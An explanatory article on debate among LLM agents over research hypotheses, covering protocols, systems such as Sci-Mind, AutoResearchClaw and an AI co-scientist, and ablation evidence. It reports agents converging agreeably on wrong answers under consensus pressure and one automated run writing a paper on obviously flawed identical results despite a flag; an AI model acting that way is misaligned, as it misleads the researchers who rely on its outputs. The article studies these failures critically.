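# Debate between LLM agents over research hypotheses: when criticism helps and when consensus pressure harms

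## What is a debate between AI agents, and what makes a hypothesis better?

In a debate between AI agents, several large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) work on the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Early experiments used debate for arithmetic and exam questions. Some systems that automate scientific research now use it for harder questions. In pre-implementation debate, their agents argue over a research hypothesis, a testable statement about something nobody yet knows, before any agent writes code or runs an experiment.

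An LLM agent is an LLM that acts over several steps, with a role, instructions and sometimes tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The agents in a debate may be copies of one model or different models, and they normally exchange only text. In a debate over a hypothesis, the proposer puts the hypothesis forward and revises it, the critic looks for faults, and the synthesiser merges the debaters' contributions into one final output. Systems divide these roles differently. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), for example, a moderator runs the discussion and writes the final proposal, listing unresolved objections as limitations.

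Debates also differ in how they end. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems settle on an answer by majority vote, a judge's ruling, or consensus, and almost all stop after a fixed number of iterations. In all of these debates, the agents cooperate on a joint product. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes them from oversight debate, in which agents argue for opposing answers so that a less capable judge can choose between them.

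### The basic protocol

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the protocol that many later studies adopt. Each agent first answers the question alone. A program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response that takes them into account. The cycle repeats for a set number of rounds, T, or until the agents agree. If M is the model, q the question and aᵢ(t) the answer of agent i after t exchanges, then:

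aᵢ(0) = M(q)

aᵢ(t) = M(q, aᵢ(t−1), the other agents' answers at t−1), for t = 1, …, T

The model samples its words partly at random, so even identical copies can start from different answers. A debate among n agents takes n × (T + 1) responses in total.

In one of their examples, agents count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent, working alone, answered 225, and another gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first corrected its count of the rubies but got the emeralds wrong and arrived at 560. It reached 595 only after a further exchange.

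The original experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, and a hundred problems per task. These are the percentages of correct answers that Du and colleagues reported:

| Method | Arithmetic | School maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 |
| One agent revising its own answer | 72.1 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| Majority vote without debate | 69.0 | 81.0 | – |
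| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 |

Debate scored highest on all three tasks, beating a single agent by about 15 points in arithmetic and by 7 or 8 points on the other two. Its lead over a plain vote is less certain, because the error margins are about two to five points and chance could explain the four-point gap on school maths. Debate also took more computation, since three agents and one exchange require six responses, while a vote among three agents requires three. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because today's leading models answer nearly all such questions correctly on their own, which leaves little room for debate to improve the results.

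Papers count debate rounds differently, so comparing their results requires checking how each one defines a round. "One round" can include an exchange between agents in one paper and no exchange in another. The least confusing method counts the independent first answers as round 0 and adds one for each exchange in which agents read the others' contributions and respond. Du and colleagues described their main experiments as "two rounds", but their diagram labels the independent answers round 1, so they ran one round if counting starts from zero. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) uses the same count as Du and colleagues, so its three-round debates contain two exchanges. In *Sci-Mind* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the first round includes a proposal and a critique of it. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the "one round of discussion" starts only after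 six agents have written five proposals each.

In the original work, Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. The debates usually converged, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed. A helpful flip is a change from a wrong answer to a correct one during debate, and a harmful flip is the reverse. Consensus pressure is the tendency of agents to move towards the group's position because others hold it, regardless of how good the reasons for it are.

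Psychologists studied the same tendency in people long before. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked volunteers to compare the lengths of lines after the rest of the group, who were in on the experiment, had all given the same wrong answer aloud. Many volunteers went along at least some of the time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with five confederates to each volunteer and found an error rate of 33%, which fell only to 25% when they paid for correct answers. In the early 1970s Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, made "groupthink" a research term for decisions in which a close-knit group's wish for agreement overrides realistic appraisal of the alternatives. His main example was the failed American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. His remedies included a rotating devil's advocate and separate groups working on the same problem,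 and agent debates use close counterparts of both. The parallel has limits. Janis blamed loyalty and cohesion, and the evidence for his theory is largely historical, with fewer than two dozen studies testing it between 1972 and 1998. Asch's volunteers could also see the right answer for themselves, which nobody can do with an untested hypothesis.

### Why argue before running the experiment

The main reason to debate a hypothesis before testing it is to avoid wasting experiments. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents*, their survey of AI research systems, that an unsound hypothesis can use up a whole experimental run before anyone notices. A debate only requires the agents to read and write text. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add in *AutoResearchClaw* that a single agent tends to confirm its own hypothesis, because the model that proposed it has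 no structural incentive to disconfirm it. Their system therefore has a separate agent, the Contrarian, look for weaknesses.

Suppose a proposer suggests that a small language model will get better at maths if it trains on problems from easy to hard instead of in random order. The critic objects that the easy problems in this data set are also the short ones, so any gain might come from length rather than difficulty. It adds that with only one training run per condition, luck alone could produce a gap. The proposer then revises the hypothesis to predict that, among problems of similar length, the easy-to-hard order will beat random order on unseen problems, averaged over five runs. The criticism is useful because it is specific, which Jia and colleagues require in their system. Every critique must name the criterion that the proposal violates, the evidence against it and a possible remedy.

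A debate is worth holding when pE > c + qV. Here c is the resources the debate uses, E is the resources the experiment would use, and p is the probability that the debate catches a flaw that would have wasted the run. The probability that the debate leads the agents to drop a good idea is q, and V is the value lost if they do. When a test takes minutes on a spare computer, E is small and running the test may be better than debating it. When it takes months of laboratory work, even a low p can justify a long debate. The term qV is hard to estimate because a system that drops a sound hypothesis before testing it normally gets no evidence of what it lost.

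### What counts as a better hypothesis

The revised training hypothesis is easier to test than the original, but nobody knows yet whether it is true. An arithmetic problem has an answer key, so a researcher can count helpful and harmful flips and see whether the debate improved the answers. A newly proposed hypothesis has no key. As Ding and colleagues put it, the field substitutes *novelty as judged*, meaning that a panel finds the idea new and interesting, for *novelty as valid*, meaning that the idea turns out to be both new and true. Qian notes that with no reference answer to converge on, any agreement has to come out of the exchange itself. The agents then risk an over-fitted consensus, in which they revise a proposal until it satisfies the critics in the debate but do not make it better by any outside test.

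Research hypotheses have no answer key, so they are judged on several criteria: whether the hypothesis is new, whether someone could test it with the time, data and equipment available, whether a result could prove it wrong, and eventually what the experiment shows. These criteria can conflict. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), early studies found that reviewers rated ideas from directly prompted LLMs as highly novel but often less feasible than human ones. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict in scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and probable, but less novel. When asked which hypotheses they would pursue, they gave probability more than twice the weight of novelty. A critic who pushes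 for a safer hypothesis may therefore raise its feasibility score but lower its novelty score, so whether the debate "improved" the hypothesis depends on which score the researcher reports.

There are three ways to get such a score. The cheapest is an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares outputs. Liu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rate InsightPro's proposals for contribution, importance, soundness and novelty without knowing which system had written them. How far to trust such ratings is disputed and seems to depend on the model and the task. Bao and colleagues tested judges from 2025, whose ratings never correlated with scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any criterion. The judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, including ones the scientists rated harshly. A newer judge did better on a different task. *The Alien Space of Science*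 (2026) had people with training in AI or computer science compare pairs of finished AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The test covered only ten pairs, and chance agreement would be 50%.

The second way of scoring is to ask human experts. They know their fields and can spot an idea that merely sounds good, but they disagree with one another and have their own tastes. To find well-informed raters, Bao and colleagues asked scientists who had recently posted preprints to rate hypotheses that LLMs had generated from the puzzle in each scientist's own paper. They collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Even in this group, senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, whatever quality they saw in them.

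Running the experiment is the most informative way to score a hypothesis, but also by far the most expensive. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or an LLM agent. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the ideas, and other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Before the work, the AI ideas had scored 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness, against 4.8 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8. With only 43 projects, that final difference was not statistically significant, but the larger drop for the AI ideas was. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the size of the drop may not hold for current systems. Still, any score given to a hypothesis before it is tested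 is a forecast, so a debate that raises the score may not have made the hypothesis itself any better.

### What a debate has to beat

A fair test also needs a suitable baseline, and the natural one is a single-pass proposal, in which one agent produces a hypothesis in one response. A debate that produces no better hypotheses than this is a waste of money. Even if its hypotheses are better, this comparison alone can't explain why, because a debate gives the agents more attempts and a second look at their work as well as other agents' arguments to read.

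In self-revision, an agent criticises and rewrites its own output without seeing any other agent's, so any improvement comes from the second look alone. On questions with known answers, this can help as much as debate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model answered 25.6% of a set of hard maths problems correctly in one attempt. Agents that revised their own work in isolation reached 61.0%, and debating agents reached 58.8% while using more than three times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

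Independent sampling separates the effect of extra attempts from the effect of discussion. The system generates several answers independently, then takes a vote or selects one. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 fairly small open models, comparing a debate among three agents with two exchanges, nine responses in all, to a vote over nine independent samples. On MMLU exam questions, a single agent scored 69.9%, debate 76.5% and the vote 76.8%. On commonsense questions, the vote beat debate by 2.3 points. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) likewise found that debate beat one agent reasoning at greater length, and that independent sampling with a vote gave the same advantage without any messages between agents.

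A comparison that matches only the number of responses favors debate, because it leaves out the tokens agents use to read. Ferreira and colleagues matched responses this way, and the two methods generated about the same amount of text. Debate still used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the agents had to reread each other's answers in every round.

Applying this test to hypotheses requires a judge or selector in place of a majority vote, because agents may produce thirty different research proposals with no shared answer to count. The selector may then account for part of any improvement. InsightPro's multi-agent version has this problem because it adds more candidates, a discussion and a selector to the single-agent version all at once. An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution, would isolate the effect of the discussion. Independent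 agents would get the same budget and selector as the debaters, but would not discuss their proposals.

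## How does debate before implementation work, step by step?

Systems that debate a hypothesis before testing it differ in who responds to whom and in what the debate must produce. In Sci-Mind (March 2026), one agent proposes and another criticises, and they alternate until their ratings of the proposal settle. In AutoResearchClaw (May 2026), three agents argue from different positions and a fourth turns their arguments into a short list of hypotheses. Google's AI co-scientist (2025) runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs and raises or lowers their ratings after each comparison, as in chess.

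### A proposer and a critic take turns

Sci-Mind builds mathematical models of practical problems, such as predicting how an invasive species will spread. The hypothesis under debate is therefore a proposed model, which consists of a set of equations and an account of the data they need. Jia and colleagues tested the system on 111 problems from student modelling contests between 2000 and 2025.

Before the debate begins, Sci-Mind searches a library of past solutions for similar problems and retrieves working code and a short description of the approach for each match. The proposer, which Jia and colleagues call the Theorist, receives the question and this retrieved material and writes a first model. The critic, called the Pragmatist, receives the model and the limits of the available data. In the equations that define the procedure, only the Pragmatist receives those limits, so the Theorist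 learns what the data cannot support mainly from the Pragmatist's objections.

The agents' instructions also give them different goals, mathematical coherence for the Theorist and feasibility for the Pragmatist. Jia and colleagues argue that a model criticising its own work tends to reinforce its biases because it writes and criticises with the same goal. They expect that pursuing coherence alone would produce elegant models with too many parameters, while pursuing feasibility alone would produce models too simple to generalise.

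The required format for a critique (criterion, evidence, remedy) keeps the Pragmatist from simply calling a model unrealistic. The Theorist then writes a new version with the earlier critiques in its prompt. A third agent, the Moderator, scores each version:

Γ = λU_T + (1 − λ)U_P

U_T, the theoretical utility, is the Theorist's rating of the model's coherence. U_P, the pragmatic utility, is the Pragmatist's rating of how well the model suits the data. Both are weighted averages over several criteria and run from 0 to 1. The constant λ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much U_T counts.

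With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the first versions averaged 0.82 for theory but only 0.41 for practicality. The second versions averaged 0.74 and 0.68. Jia and colleagues do not report the value of λ they used, but if both sides count equally (λ = 0.5), the joint scores are:

Round 1: 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.615

Round 2: 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.71

After the first round of criticism, the Theorist gave up some mathematical quality to make the models workable, which raised the joint score at equal weights. The two versions tie at a λ of about 0.77. At λ = 0.8, the revision would lower the joint score from 0.738 to 0.728, so someone who cares mostly about theory would conclude that the criticism made the models slightly worse.

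In Sci-Mind, round 1 is the version the Theorist wrote before receiving any criticism, so it corresponds to round 0 in a count from zero. From round 3 onwards, both ratings rose together and the joint score levelled off. Jia and colleagues conclude that the large errors were gone by the later rounds, which mostly dealt with edge cases.

All of these scores come from the agents in the debate. The Theorist rates the coherence of its own model, and the Pragmatist rates a revision that the Theorist wrote to answer the Pragmatist's complaints. The jump from 0.41 to 0.68 therefore shows that the Theorist responded to the criticism, but not that the criticism was right, because an over-fitted consensus would produce the same rising curve.

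### When the exchange stops

Sci-Mind ends a debate when two conditions hold in the same round, r:

|Γ(r) − Γ(r−1)| < ε

min{U_T, U_P} > γ

The first condition is that the joint score changes by no more than ε between rounds. The second is that the lower of the two ratings exceeds γ. Without the second condition, a debate could settle on a model that is strong in theory but impractical. Suppose a model scores 0.95 for theory and 0.30 for practicality two rounds in a row. With equal weights, the joint score stays at 0.625, but a γ of 0.6 would keep the debate going because the practicality score is too low.

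If the agents do not meet both conditions within six rounds, the Moderator keeps the version with the highest joint score from any round. This prevents a bad late revision from replacing a good early version. However, the fallback sets no minimum score, so a model that failed the practicality test in every round can still go forward if its joint score is the best of the six.

Most debates ended before the six-round limit. With GPT-4o, the most common stopping point was round 4, after three revisions, and only 12 of the 111 problems used all six rounds. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged 3.6 rounds and met the stopping conditions on 94% of problems. The weaker Qwen-2.5-72B averaged 4.8 rounds and met them on 82%. Even DeepSeek-R1's first versions scored well below the practicality floor, which Jia and colleagues take as evidence that stronger models need the critic too. But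 the critic also assigns the practicality ratings, which weakens this evidence.

The stopping rule does not test for the equilibrium that Jia and colleagues describe, in which neither agent can improve its own score without lowering the other's. With equal weights, a model that scores 0.80 for theory and 0.70 for practicality has a joint score of 0.75, and so does a revision that scores 0.70 and 0.80. The change in Γ is zero even though the Theorist may have rewritten the whole model, and with a floor of 0.6 the debate would end there. A steady score can also mean that the Theorist has stopped producing new ideas. Because each critique affects only the next version, no revision addresses the critique from the final round.

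The debate produces one model. Another part of Sci-Mind converts it into a structured plan that lists the variables, functions, inputs and outputs. A Verifier agent then checks that the plan matches the model before the system writes code.

### From a differential equation to a map of counties

One test problem was to forecast how an invasive species would spread across 48 counties under three climate scenarios. The data set gave the population in each county, some environmental measurements and a table showing which counties share a border. It had no coordinates or distances.

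The library search returned earlier cases that used the Fisher–KPP equation, a standard description of a population that grows and spreads through continuous space:

∂n/∂t = D∇²n + rn(1 − n/n_max)

Here n is the population density at a point, D sets how fast the population spreads, r is its growth rate and n_max is the highest density the land can support. The Laplacian, ∇²n, compares the density at each point with the density immediately around it. A program needs values on a fine spatial grid to calculate it. County totals are far too coarse, and a table of borders does not give the distance between two places.

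The Theorist therefore replaced the equation with a model that moves in steps across a graph, a network in which each county is a node and each shared border is a link:

n(t+1) = L(I + αA)n(t)

The list n(t) holds every county's population at step t. A is the border table, with 1 for neighbouring counties and 0 for all other pairs, and I keeps each county's existing population in place. The constant α sets how much spreads to each neighbour, and L applies local growth, which depends on the environmental measurements. Suppose three counties in a row have populations of 100, 0 and 0, and ignore growth. If α is 0.1, the populations are 100, 10 and 0 after one step. After two steps they are 101, 20 and 1, so the species has reached the third county even though the program doesn't use the distance to it.

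Sci-Mind's code ran and produced five-year forecasts for all three scenarios, with a typical error of 12.3 in cross-validation (tests on data the program had held back). Jia and colleagues give no error for a competing model, so this result shows that the revised plan was workable but not that its forecasts were good. The formula also adds arrivals to a county without subtracting them from the county they left, which suits a plant that scatters seeds better than an animal that migrates.

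The objection to the first model was easy to check. Anyone could open the data set and see that it had no grid, so the Theorist had good reason to accept it. Many objections to a research hypothesis can't be checked this way. A critic who calls an idea unoriginal, or predicts that an effect will be too small to matter, may be wrong, but the Theorist would receive that critique in the same three-part format.

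### Three roles and a synthesiser

AutoResearchClaw takes a research idea to a finished paper in 23 stages, and the hypothesis debate is the eighth. By then the system has searched the literature, summarised the relevant papers and listed the gaps between them. It feeds that list into the debate, along with lessons from earlier runs, which lose half their weight every 30 days.

Three agents then discuss what to test. The Innovator proposes risky hypotheses that challenge common assumptions, often borrowing ideas from other fields. The Pragmatist asks whether the available hardware and time are enough to test them. The Contrarian looks for weaknesses and confounds (other causes that could explain the same result). The agents also criticise one another's contributions. Liu and colleagues, who built the system, do not state how many rounds this takes. A synthesiser then reads the arguments and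 writes two to four falsifiable hypotheses.

Each hypothesis must include an argument for its novelty, a measurable prediction, a condition that would count as failure and the baselines the experiment needs. For the easy-to-hard training hypothesis, the prediction might be a gain of two points on unseen problems. The failure condition might be that the gain disappears among problems of similar length, and the baseline would be random order. This format keeps the Contrarian's objection about length in the plan, so the experiment can test it and the debaters do not have to settle it.

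The agents' roles depend on the field. In particle physics, a Theorist proposes new laws and symmetries, a Phenomenologist works out what signals they would leave, and an Experimentalist considers what the detector would miss and which signals background noise could imitate. This resembles how physicists divide their work, and it makes the disagreement more specific than a general argument for and against a hypothesis.

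Liu and colleagues tried panels of two, three and five debaters, with ten runs for each size. Two agents ended up arguing for and against, and their hypotheses were 23% less varied. Five agents used 67% more tokens than three but added only 8% more variety, because the extra agents mostly repeated the others. Liu and colleagues chose three agents for machine learning. With so few runs and no stated margin of error, the 8% could easily be noise, but the increase in token use is large enough to take seriously.

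A run meant to compare cross-validation methods on small samples shows how the synthesiser handles objections. Cross-validation trains a model on part of a data set and tests it on the rest to estimate how well it will do on new data. The Pragmatist warned that leave-one-out cross-validation might not fit the time limit. That method trains a separate model for every data point, so 100 points need 100 models, while the common five-part split needs only five. The Contrarian doubted that the experiment could detect any meaningful difference between the methods. The synthesiser accepted both objections and narrowed the set of hypotheses.

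That run also included scripted human guidance, which told the system to check the same two things. In a fully automatic run on the same topic, the agents accepted their hypotheses without asking whether the methods would give distinguishable results. The results then showed exactly zero bias and zero variance for all eight methods. An automatic check flagged the identical numbers, but the system still wrote a paper about them. A panel with a Contrarian can therefore miss a basic design flaw, and the successful run does not show that the agents would have found it without the guidance.

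If an experiment shows that the approach is fundamentally wrong, AutoResearchClaw can return to the hypothesis stage and debate again with the failure as new evidence, although its algorithm allows only two passes through that stage. Sci-Mind has no equivalent step. When its code fails, it repairs the code and keeps the model chosen in the debate.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on machine-learning topics with small experiments that take less than ten minutes on one processor core, so preventing one saves very little. A bad hypothesis can waste more than one, though, because the system may refine the experiment up to ten times before giving up. A whole run costs about $3–15 in model use. When experiments are this small, the debate is worthwhile mainly if it leads to better hypotheses.

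### A tournament of hypotheses

A scientist gives the AI co-scientist a research goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints on the answer. One agent generates hypotheses from the literature, and another reviews them for errors and novelty. A ranking agent then runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs. For the leading candidates, it stages a debate of several turns about which is better, while weaker candidates get a quicker comparison. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the system ranks the hypotheses repeatedly and adds new knowledge as the tournament goes on.

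The model simulates each debate by writing a discussion among imaginary experts and then naming a winner. No separate agent has its own hypothesis to defend. This removes one source of consensus pressure, since no proposer has to give way to a group. It also means the imaginary experts share all of the model's blind spots, and one response contains both the argument and the verdict.

The system converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. A player's rating predicts how often that player will win, and each result moves the rating up or down according to how surprising it was. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of hypotheses A and B, the expected score of A is:

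E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, the new rating of A is:

R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and the constant K limits how far one match can move a rating.

In the co-scientist, a new hypothesis starts at 1200. Suppose it is matched against one rated 1300, and K is 32, a common value in chess. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or about 0.36. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20.5 points, and rises to 1220.5. Its opponent loses the same amount and drops to 1279.5. If the higher-rated hypothesis had won instead, it would have gained only 11.5 points and the new one would have lost 11.5, because that result was more likely.

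Comparing every pair of 100 hypotheses would take 4,950 debates. Elo ratings let the system run far fewer, because a win over a highly rated hypothesis is also indirect evidence that the winner is stronger than the hypotheses its opponent has beaten. The co-scientist prioritizes matches between similar hypotheses and matches that involve new or highly ranked ones.

The shortcut works only if research ideas can be ranked in a single order of merit, which may not be possible. One hypothesis might beat a second because it is more original, the second might beat a third because it is easier to test, and the third might beat the first because it has more evidence. Elo would still give each a rating, but their order could depend on which pairs were compared most recently.

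The ratings are also relative. Adding 100 points to every rating would change none of the predictions, so a rating of 1400 means only that a hypothesis has done well against the others in the pool. The top hypothesis in a poor pool is still poor. An LLM judge's opinion decides each match, whereas chess players can see the result on the board. The ratings therefore summarize the judge's preferences, and running more matches only measures those same preferences more precisely.

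Another agent in the system creates new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the leading ones. The new versions compete in the tournament alongside the originals, so a bad revision cannot erase a good idea. A different agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the instructions for later cycles. Google DeepMind reports that the system also checks claims against the scientific literature and can search the web and specialised databases, including ChEMBL for drug-like molecules and UniProt for proteins. These checks can expose a factual error that a debate among copies of one model would miss, but they are less useful for judging whether a hypothesis that fits the known facts is true.

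The output is a ranked set of hypotheses and research proposals. The co-scientist does not run experiments, as Liu and colleagues note in their comparison of research systems. *Nature* published a paper on it on 19 May 2026. According to the press notice from Nature Asia (2026), its developers designed it to work with researchers and keep them involved throughout. Scientists therefore decide which hypotheses to test, and they have tested some in the laboratory.

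### Agreement, a merged text or a ranking

Sci-Mind requires something close to agreement, because a normal debate can end only when the Theorist's and the Pragmatist's ratings are both above the floor, though neither agent ever declares that it agrees. This puts pressure on the Theorist, since a low rating from the Pragmatist keeps the debate open. If the Pragmatist is wrong and does not change its rating, the Theorist can either alter a sound model or wait for the round limit. No other agent decides who was right, as the Moderator only adds up the scores.

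AutoResearchClaw's debaters do not have to agree, because a synthesiser merges their output into hypotheses either way. This gives the synthesiser a lot of control over the result. It can turn an objection into a failure condition, as the required format encourages, but it can also drop the objection or blend two incompatible ideas into a vaguer one that no debater proposed. Asking for two to four hypotheses reduces the need to blend, because rival ideas can stay separate.

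The co-scientist needs only a ranking, so two hypotheses that contradict each other can both stay in the pool, and a losing hypothesis keeps its original wording. If the judge undervalues an unusual idea, a scientist can still find it, although few people will read to the bottom of a long list.

None of the three procedures can easily end with the result that no hypothesis is worth testing. Sci-Mind's fallback passes on the best-scoring model even if its score is below the floor. AutoResearchClaw requires at least two falsifiable hypotheses, so a debate that rejected every idea would fail the stage's acceptance test. The co-scientist's tournament always ranks some hypothesis first. A scientist using the co-scientist can still read the top hypotheses and decide to test none of them, but a fully automatic run of Sci-Mind or AutoResearchClaw goes on to plan the work and write the code.

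## Do debated hypotheses beat those proposed in a single pass?

LLM judges usually score debated hypotheses higher than hypotheses from a single agent. The gap can be large when the single agent gets only one attempt, but in one study it nearly disappeared when that agent could criticise and revise its own work. None of the studies below let a single agent use the debaters' whole budget for independent proposals, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the argument rather than the extra work.

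### Taking the debate out of AutoResearchClaw

Liu and colleagues tested AutoResearchClaw with and without debate. They ran the system on ten machine-learning topics without human guidance, three times per topic, and kept the highest-scoring paper from each set of three. Those papers averaged 5.62 out of 10 with debate and 4.25 without it. Three papers reached the acceptance score of 5 with debate, compared with one without it. A gap this large would be very unlikely if debate made no difference (p = 0.003).

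Both versions completed a paper on all ten topics, so their averages cover the same set. The other ablations are harder to interpret. Without automatic code repair, for example, the system finished only six papers, and its average of 4.83 excludes the topics on which it failed.

The debate ablation has a different problem, because it appears to remove two debates at once. AutoResearchClaw holds one debate before implementation and another after the experiment, in which an Optimist, a Skeptic and a Methodologist discuss the results. Liu and colleagues attribute the 1.37-point drop in quality to the loss of both the Pragmatist, who filters out infeasible hypotheses, and the Skeptic, who questions weak findings. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop comes from the first debate.

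In their tests of scripted human guidance, single runs without guidance averaged 4.03. Guidance before the experiment, on the literature, the hypotheses and the design, raised the average only to 4.28. Guidance after the experiment raised it to 5.08, and guidance at both stages raised it to 7.27. Better hypotheses seem to have mattered little to the final paper unless the system also handled the results well. If debate works the same way, each panel's effect depends on the other, and separating the effects would take four versions of the system: with both panels, with neither, and with each alone. Each average covers only six to eight valid papers, so the evidence is inconclusive.

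Keeping the best of three runs also makes the result harder to interpret. It raised the full system's score from 4.03 to 5.62, a larger gain than debate produced. Some of that rise is an artefact, because the highest of three noisy scores will be above average even if the three papers are equally good. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule favours whichever version has more variable scores. The scores also appear to come from the system's own quality check rather than from outside reviewers.

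One comparison suggests that debate uses compute efficiently. A single run with debate averaged 4.03, close to the 4.25 that the system without debate reached with three attempts per topic. The debates add text exchanges to only two of the system's 23 stages, so they probably take much less compute than two more complete runs. This is a rough estimate that combines two experiments, and it doesn't separate the effects of the two panels.

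### Adding one part of the debate at a time

Jia and colleagues learned more from their ablation because they also tested versions between no debate and the full debate. They ran every version with GPT-4o on the same 111 modelling problems, and automated evaluators rated the rigour of each resulting model from 1 to 10.

| Version of Sci-Mind | Modelling rigour | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
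| No debate | 7.45 | – |
| One agent revising its own model | 7.68 | 0.23 |
| Two debaters with the same goal | 7.92 | 0.24 |
| Theorist and Pragmatist without the Moderator | 8.35 | 0.43 |
| Full debate | 8.92 | 0.57 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 1.47 points. A single agent gains 0.23 of those points without debate, by reviewing its own work, and a separate critic with the same goal adds only 0.24 more. Most of the gain appears only when the critic has a different goal from the proposer, which suggests that adding more copies of the same agent would be a poor use of money.

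The two smallest gains could be noise, since the scores have standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.24 across three evaluation runs. The larger gains are less likely to be noise, but their cause is less certain than Jia and colleagues suggest. They attribute the full 1.00-point gap between same-goal debate and the complete system to the agents' opposing goals, which is correct if the same-goal debaters also had a Moderator. If those debaters had no Moderator, the opposing goals added 0.43 points and the Moderator added the rest.

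The Moderator may also help in ways other than improving criticism. Jia and colleagues credit it with keeping the agents from stopping too early on a poor model, and it picks the best version if they reach the round limit. Some of the 0.57 points may therefore come from extra rounds or from choosing among several versions, both of which a single agent could do without debate.

Sci-Mind also benefited from its library of past solutions. The average score over four criteria, including rigour and practicality, fell from 9.14 to 8.46 without debate and to 8.40 without the library. The library had a much larger effect than debate on whether the code ran. Without the library, 55.2% of programs ran, compared with 94.0% without debate and 96.4% for the full system. Conversation between agents did not guarantee good results. AutoGen, a general framework for agents that talk to one another, averaged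 7.73 with the same model, while MM-Agent, a system built for mathematical modelling, averaged 8.43.

Sci-Mind's table lacks a row for independent sampling. In a simple control, the Theorist would write four models (the usual number in a GPT-4o debate) without criticism, and the Moderator would choose the highest-rated one. A score close to 8.92 would mean that the Pragmatist's objections had added little, while a score close to 7.68 would make the case for debate much stronger.

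### A large gain in novelty

The biggest effect on proposals comes from InsightAgents, which *Distill, Debate, Discover* introduced in October 2026. InsightAgents gives each of three expert agents a summary of a different line of research. The experts rank research problems, develop one proposal over several rounds and revise it after comments from a critic. In the version without debate, a single agent received all three summaries, chose a problem, drafted a proposal, reviewed it against the critic's five criteria and revised it, all in one response. Proposals from both versions then went through the same final rewrite, which kept their format and length similar.

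Claude Opus 4.8 compared the two versions on 30 topics. A score of 50 would mean that it preferred each version equally often. The single agent scored as follows:

| Criterion | Score without debate |
|---|---|
| Novelty | 19.2 |
| Significance | 40.0 |
| Feasibility | 51.7 |
| Clarity | 42.5 |
| Expected effectiveness | 11.7 |
| Average | 33.0 |

With 30 topics, chance alone could move a score up to about 18 points from 50. The results for novelty and expected effectiveness are well outside that range, but those for significance and clarity are not. Removing debate also lowered scores far more than removing the parts that connect the system to the literature. The average was 47.3 when the experts received plain abstracts instead of the research summaries, and 49.5 when the model wrote the summaries from memory.

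Debate did not make InsightAgents' proposals more feasible, although catching impractical plans is one of the main reasons to have a critic. In Sci-Mind, the practicality score rose from 8.60 without debate to 9.15 with it. The difference may come from the critics' instructions. Sci-Mind's Pragmatist checks only feasibility, while the critic in InsightAgents also reviews scientific contribution, soundness, consistency and clarity. The experts in InsightAgents can answer its objections by adding controls and measurements, which would make a study more convincing but harder to carry out.

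The single agent in this test has to draft, criticise and rewrite its proposal in one response, which may be a weak form of self-revision. A stricter test would return the draft to the agent in a separate request for each revision, and ask it to revise as many times as the debaters do.

Debate also uses many more resources. According to the cost figures in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, choosing a problem and developing the proposal takes 21 model calls and costs about 6.2 cents per topic. The version without debate replaces all of this with a single response. The final rewrite costs 0.68 cents. If a single-agent proposal costs about as much as that rewrite, nine of them would cost about the same as one debate.

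### Scoring rules that favour a debate

*Multi-Persona Debate System for Automated Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Kim et al., 2026) tested debate on 30 problems in battery design. Each problem came from a published paper, which was withheld from the system. Two debaters, one concerned with materials and the other with manufacturing, read up to 500 abstracts each and argued for three rounds before a moderator wrote the final proposal. Each debater had a persona, a professional viewpoint that the system derived from the abstracts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the proposals and also scored them out of 20, with the method behind each one hidden.

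| Information given to the model | Single response | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| No literature | 8.93 | – |
| Literature | 6.90 | 12.67 |
| Literature and personas | 9.00 | 13.27 |

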